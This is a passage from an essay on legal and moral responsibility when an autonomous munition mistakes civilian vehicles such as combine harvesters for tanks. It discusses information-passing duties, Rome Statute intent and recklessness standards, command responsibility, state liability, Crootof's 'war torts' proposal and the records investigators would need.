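| Commander | Traffic, season, value of the target, other weapons available | Whether, where and when to launch | Launching over a road that nobody has watched |
| Operator | The settings, the software version, any fault the munition reports | Entering the area and time limit, stopping a faulty launch | Entering yesterday's square, or loading a version nobody approved |

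A commander with an hour to decide has no time to discover technical flaws, such as mud confusing the network, and a developer cannot know the local conditions that day, such as a harvest that began in the morning. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, holds that commanders are morally responsible only if they decide freely, know the circumstances and can act on what they know. If someone gives a commander only some of the facts to get a particular decision, Devitt thinks the commander is no longer free enough to be responsible for it. The blame should then move to whoever withheld the other facts.

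In practice, the blame may instead fall on people such as the operator who pressed the button. Devitt uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame when a complex system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

### When everyone acts reasonably

Suppose the testers film 15,000 civilian vehicles on farm roads in May and June, and the munition attacks none of them. Their report lists every type of vehicle they filmed, but no combine harvesters, because the harvest starts in July. The reviewer approves the munition for "farmland, by day", a category that the army has used for other weapons for years without trouble. In August a commander counts the trucks on the road, confirms that the mission falls within the approval and picks a quiet hour. The operator enters the right square.

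Twelve harvesters are working there, and the munition mistakes one harvester in ten for a tank. If it passes over all twelve, the chance that it attacks one is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

A court that examined these people one at a time might clear them all, even though the army had the information it needed. The test report showed that nobody had tried the munition on harvesters, and the commander could see harvesters from the launch point, but no one person knew both facts. The philosopher Luciano Floridi would hold everyone in such a network responsible, without blaming any of them, to give them all a reason to be more careful, but this doesn't tell them what to do differently.

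A duty to pass on information would require each person to tell the next what their work did not cover, in terms the next person can check. A commander can use a warning such as "no trials after June, and no combine harvesters", but not "performance may vary in untested conditions". The commander would have a matching duty to ask about anything in view that the approval does not mention, and to hold off until someone answers. Units would also have to report back, so one that finds a burnt harvester should tell the developers and every other unit with the same software. The army should put a named person in charge of these handovers, so that someone is responsible the next time nobody connects two facts.

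Under this duty, either the reviewer in the August case would have breached the standard by not mentioning the missing months, or the commander would have breached it by ignoring them. The duty would not help with facts that nobody has, such as a decoy the enemy invented the night before. A developer could also hide the warning about harvesters on page 400, so the duty should require warnings that the recipient can reasonably find and understand.

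### Why carelessness is rarely a war crime

If the warning about harvesters was on the first page and the commander never read it, the commander was negligent, but the failure is very unlikely to be a war crime.

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person is guilty only if they acted with "intent and knowledge", unless the Statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The definitions of the most relevant crimes also specify a state of mind. One crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, and another is launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. A commander who sincerely believed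 that the munition would spare farm vehicles would therefore have a defence, even if the belief was foolish.

An 8% chance of hitting a truck is far from meeting the standard of "will occur". Across 100 such launches, though, the chance of hitting at least one truck is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%, so a general who approves the whole campaign can be practically certain that a truck will be hit. The general would probably still not be directing attacks at civilians, because the intended targets are tanks. A prosecutor would have to show that the expected deaths were clearly excessive compared with the military advantage.

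Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol counts recklessness as "wilful" conduct, and describes it as accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, likewise says that courts could convict someone who recklessly deployed an autonomous weapon in a city when the weapon could not tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. At the ICC, one chamber thought in 2007 that Article 30 could cover people who accept a known risk, but another required near certainty in 2009, and later judgments have mostly followed the second. Some lawyers reply that the words "unless otherwise provided" leave room for recklessness in crimes that the Statute defines as "wilful".

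The narrower reading fits the text of Article 30 better. If Leveringhaus is right that launching autonomous weapons near civilians is usually reckless, many such launches could be crimes under the Yugoslav tribunal's approach, but under this reading few would be crimes at the ICC.

Negligence is even further from being a war crime. The ICRC's commentary says that failing to seek precise information deserves at least disciplinary punishment, which would fit the commander who ignored the first page. Crootof opposes going further. Criminal law aims to eliminate the conduct it covers, whereas negligence law allows some accidents and requires only precautions whose benefits justify the burden. The law of war also permits some unintended civilian deaths. Crootof fears that if negligence were a war crime, every commander would be a war criminal, and prosecutions would either look political or never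 happen.

This goes too far, because only commanders who fell below the standard of care would be guilty. Some national laws already allow such convictions. American military law punishes culpable negligence that kills, and Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow courts to convict people of negligently committed war crimes. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence because he had passed on what he mistook for an order to kill enemy wounded. But Crootof's worry about fairness is sound where the error lies in a network that the commander could not inspect.

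### "Should have known"

Command responsibility comes closer to punishing carelessness. It makes superiors criminally liable for crimes by subordinates under their effective control if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) explains that commanders have "reason to know" only once they receive information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry", so they have no duty to seek out such information.

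The Rome Statute is stricter with military commanders, who are liable if they "should have known". The ICC chamber that rejected recklessness in 2009 read this as covering negligent ignorance, and said commanders must actively find out what their troops are doing.

That duty applies only when a subordinate commits a crime, and a munition cannot commit one, so it does not cover the farm road case, which seems to need a duty like it. Under this doctrine, a brigade commander could be liable for failing to find out that a junior officer was deliberately sending munitions at farm trucks, but not for failing to find out that the munition confuses harvesters with tanks.

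### Is there an accountability gap?

Human Rights Watch concludes that when an autonomous weapon unlawfully kills civilians, there may be no one to hold personally responsible. The weapon has no intentions and cannot experience punishment. Its operator is directly responsible only if they meant to commit a crime. Command responsibility fails because the weapon commits no crime, may give no warning, may act too fast for anyone to stop it, and cannot be punished.

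Civil courts offer little more, even in the United States, where suing is comparatively easy. The government is immune from claims over its policy choices, combat, and events in foreign countries. This immunity prevented the families of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 from suing the government, and the company that made the air-defence system was immune too. Even without immunity, a family would have to prove that the weapon was defective. A civilian's death does not prove a defect, because the law of war allows some civilian deaths, so the weapon may have worked as its makers intended.

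American law has a rule similar to the duty to pass on information. A contractor that followed the government's specifications loses its immunity if it deliberately hid a danger it knew about and the government did not. This gives developers a reason to report that the munition attacks harvesters, but it also discourages them from testing it on harvesters, because the rule doesn't cover dangers they never discovered. A better rule would also cover dangers that reasonable tests would have revealed.

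Human Rights Watch also asks whether learning of one weapon's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about others of the same model. It should for the munition, because all copies run the same software. That narrows the accountability gap after the first known mistake, but only if somebody examines the wreck and shares the findings.

Human Rights Watch wants states to close the gap by banning these weapons. Temple Law School's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that the gap already exists, although sources disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons are in use there.

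The usual reply is that commanders and states remain responsible. Human Rights Watch itself accepts that it would be fairly easy to hold a state responsible for its weapons' unlawful acts. Pacholska explains why in *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction*. A state is responsible for any breach of its obligations by its officials, usually regardless of what they intended. The commander is such an official, so the state's responsibility depends on the decision to use the weapon, not on whether software can break the law.

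Pacholska tests this on an invented case. Villagers carrying machetes flee from fighters toward a military base at night and do not respond to warnings. A defensive system flags them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to look, they wrongly confirm hostile intent, and the commander orders the system to fire. Pacholska thinks this was an honest and reasonable mistake that broke no rule, provided no other precaution was feasible. In the other version, the system fires by itself. The army could have done more to verify the target, so this is a breach, and the state is responsible for it. By the same reasoning, launching the munition without a video link might be a breach if a link and someone to watch it were feasible.

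The first version shows the weakness of the reply, because a reasonable mistake may not be a breach, and without a breach the state is not responsible either. Pacholska finds some support for this in a 2005 decision by the claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. The commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had damaged civilian property, but found too little evidence of intentional targeting or other unlawful conduct. Pacholska therefore attributes the gap to the law of war rather than to AI.

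Both sides seem partly right. The treatment of the Vincennes families shows that victims could be left without a remedy even when people approved the shot. Autonomous weapons are likely to make such cases more common, because they allow more killing that no person specifically chose.

Holding the commander responsible can also be unfair. Pacholska considers a future weapon that can rewrite its own rules of operation. It passes its review, and a commander uses it in conditions like those of its trials, but it still kills civilians. Pacholska suggests treating such a weapon's conduct as the state's own, as an official's would be, so that the state is responsible even if the commander is not shown to be at fault. Blaming the commander would be about as unfair with the munition, although its software has fixed weights and cannot rewrite its rules.

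### Accepting the blame in advance

Taddeo and Blanchard look for a person who can fairly take moral responsibility. They hold that blaming someone is normally fair only if that person intended the outcome, helped to cause it, understood the likely consequences and had a choice. An unforeseen strike does not meet all of these conditions. They therefore propose a "moral gambit", in which a person volunteers, before designing, building or using the weapon, to take the blame if it does something unforeseen. The person must understand that this may happen.

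The gambit has strict conditions. Nobody may order a person to make the gambit, and it cannot simply come with a job. The person must know the technology and the place where the army will use it. The army must be able to trace how people built the weapon and decided to use it, and must have a process for finding mistakes and making amends.

Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal autonomous weapons. With a lethal weapon, the person taking the gambit would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, so nobody may gamble their lives on software whose targets aren't fully predictable. They argue that even soldiers who give up their right not to be attacked expect an enemy to kill them on purpose, not because a gamble on software failed.

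The line between lethal and non-lethal is the weakest part of this. Taddeo and Blanchard draw it by purpose, so a weapon used only to destroy equipment is non-lethal even if it might kill. The munition over the farm road is presumably lethal, because tanks have crews. If the army sent it to destroy an unattended radar beside the same road, it would count as non-lethal, but it could hit the same grain truck. They require armies to reduce the risk of unintended deaths as far as possible in such cases. But that requirement is mainly about the danger to people like the driver, so it would be simpler to regulate that danger directly.

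Accepting blame also doesn't make a launch careful. A commander could sincerely accept blame for whatever happens and still launch an untested weapon over a busy road. Junior officers may find it hard to refuse the blame when their superiors want them to accept it. The proposal is more useful for prompting questions, since people who must accept the consequences in writing have a strong reason to ask for the trial report first.

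### Making the state pay

Under fault-based liability, a state would pay for a burnt truck only if someone had failed to take due care. Crootof proposes "war torts", civil wrongs for which a state would have to compensate victims even if no one was guilty of a crime. Under this proposal, states would be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, however careful they had been. A state could defend itself against a claim by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

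Crootof argues that when a complex weapon goes wrong, it will be nearly impossible to prove who failed to take care. States are also best placed to make the weapons safer, and can afford to pay. National laws often impose strict liability on activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully, and using an autonomous weapon appears to be one.

If a reasonable mistake does not violate the law of war, as Pacholska argues, the proposal may not require a state to pay when a careful launch burns a grain truck. A later article of the same name, Crootof's *War Torts* (2022), avoids this problem by proposing that states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts as well as unlawful ones. This would cover the truck driver's family whichever view of mistakes is correct, but it would also cover harm from every other weapon and so be much more expensive.

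The two kinds of liability also affect an army's choices differently. Suppose again that a $20,000 thermal camera cuts the chance of hitting a truck from 8% to 4%, and that each death costs $5 million.

- Under strict liability, the army expects to pay $400,000 per launch without the camera. With it, the total is $220,000, including the camera, so the army buys it.
- Under fault-based liability, the army also buys the camera, because leaving it out would be negligent. After that, it pays nothing for the trucks it still hits, and an expected loss of $200,000 per launch falls on the drivers' families.

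If a launch is worth only $100,000 to the army, strict liability gives it a reason not to launch, while fault-based liability does not. Crootof likewise argues that strict liability encourages people to consider how often they do something dangerous as well as how carefully they do it.

This works only if the payments are close to the real loss. If the payment is $10,000 per death, a careless launch is cheaper than a careful one. Existing payments give little reason to expect adequate compensation. Crootof reports that the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and families of the dead in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and spring 2007. It paid $61.8 million for Flight 655 without admitting fault.

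Crootof takes such payments as a sign that states object more to being blamed than to paying. That may be so, but a government that pays voluntarily can set the amount and stop whenever it likes. A treaty could make payment compulsory if reluctant governments accepted it, but victims would still need somewhere to bring a claim. In 2016 only 72 of the United Nations' 193 members accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so Crootof suggests a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could sue on victims' behalf.

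Human Rights Watch objects that compensation without fault is not accountability, because it condemns nobody and does little to deter. The arithmetic above suggests that large payments would deter states. But Human Rights Watch is right that such compensation condemns nobody, and this helps to show why strict liability cannot replace a standard of care. A commander deciding whether to launch needs to know what precautions to take, and can't learn that from a bill that reaches the treasury years later. A rich state should not be able to skip the trials by paying compensation instead. An army also needs a finding of fault to discipline an officer fairly, or to decide whether to change its procedures or software.

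Strict liability would support the standard by giving states a financial reason to measure their weapons' error rates. A state that never measured its munition's error rate in autumn would still have to pay for every truck the munition hit in that season.

### What an investigator needs

Even strict liability requires proof that a particular state's weapon hit a particular truck. A finding that someone failed to take care requires much more, because investigators have to reconstruct what each person knew before the strike. For the munition, they would need:

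- the software version and threshold, to check that the army launched the version it had tested
- the area, time limit and target class that the operator entered
- the final images and scores, with the munition's position and the state of its radio link
- the trial reports, including those on versions that failed, and the legal reviewer's conditions
- whatever the commander received about the weapon, the traffic and the season, with the time it arrived

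Most of this exists before launch and is easy to keep. The final images are harder to get because jamming may stop them from arriving. Without them, investigators may not be able to tell whether the network misclassified the truck as a tank or a mechanical fault sent the munition into it. The difference matters legally because, as Pacholska notes, a simple mechanical malfunction usually excuses a state, while a design failure that its weapons review overlooked may not.

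To help with the commander's part, Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the instructions that patients leave about their future medical care. Commanders would practise with an autonomous system in simulations slow enough for people to follow, then set out in advance what it may do. After an incident, investigators could compare the directive with what happened. Devitt acknowledges that the medical version has often failed to improve outcomes, because patients' circumstances change in ways they did not foresee. A one-hour search for tanks is easier to describe in advance than the end of a life, but an unexpected harvester would cause the same kind of problem.

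Armies may not want such records. Under fault-based liability, a log can prove that an officer ignored a warning, so an army that keeps poor logs is harder to hold to account. Strict liability weakens this incentive, because the state pays either way, but it gives the army a new reason not to investigate whether a burnt vehicle was civilian. Human Rights Watch expects governments to claim that the technology is a state secret if victims sue. Investigators from outside the unit, with clearance to see the software and the trial reports, would reduce that problem.

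The law could also presume that a state was negligent if it cannot produce the munition's launch settings and trial reports. Crootof notes that national courts sometimes presume negligence from the accident itself unless there is evidence of how the defendant behaved. The state should not lose merely because jamming stopped the last images from arriving, since it could still defend itself with the documents it had before launch.
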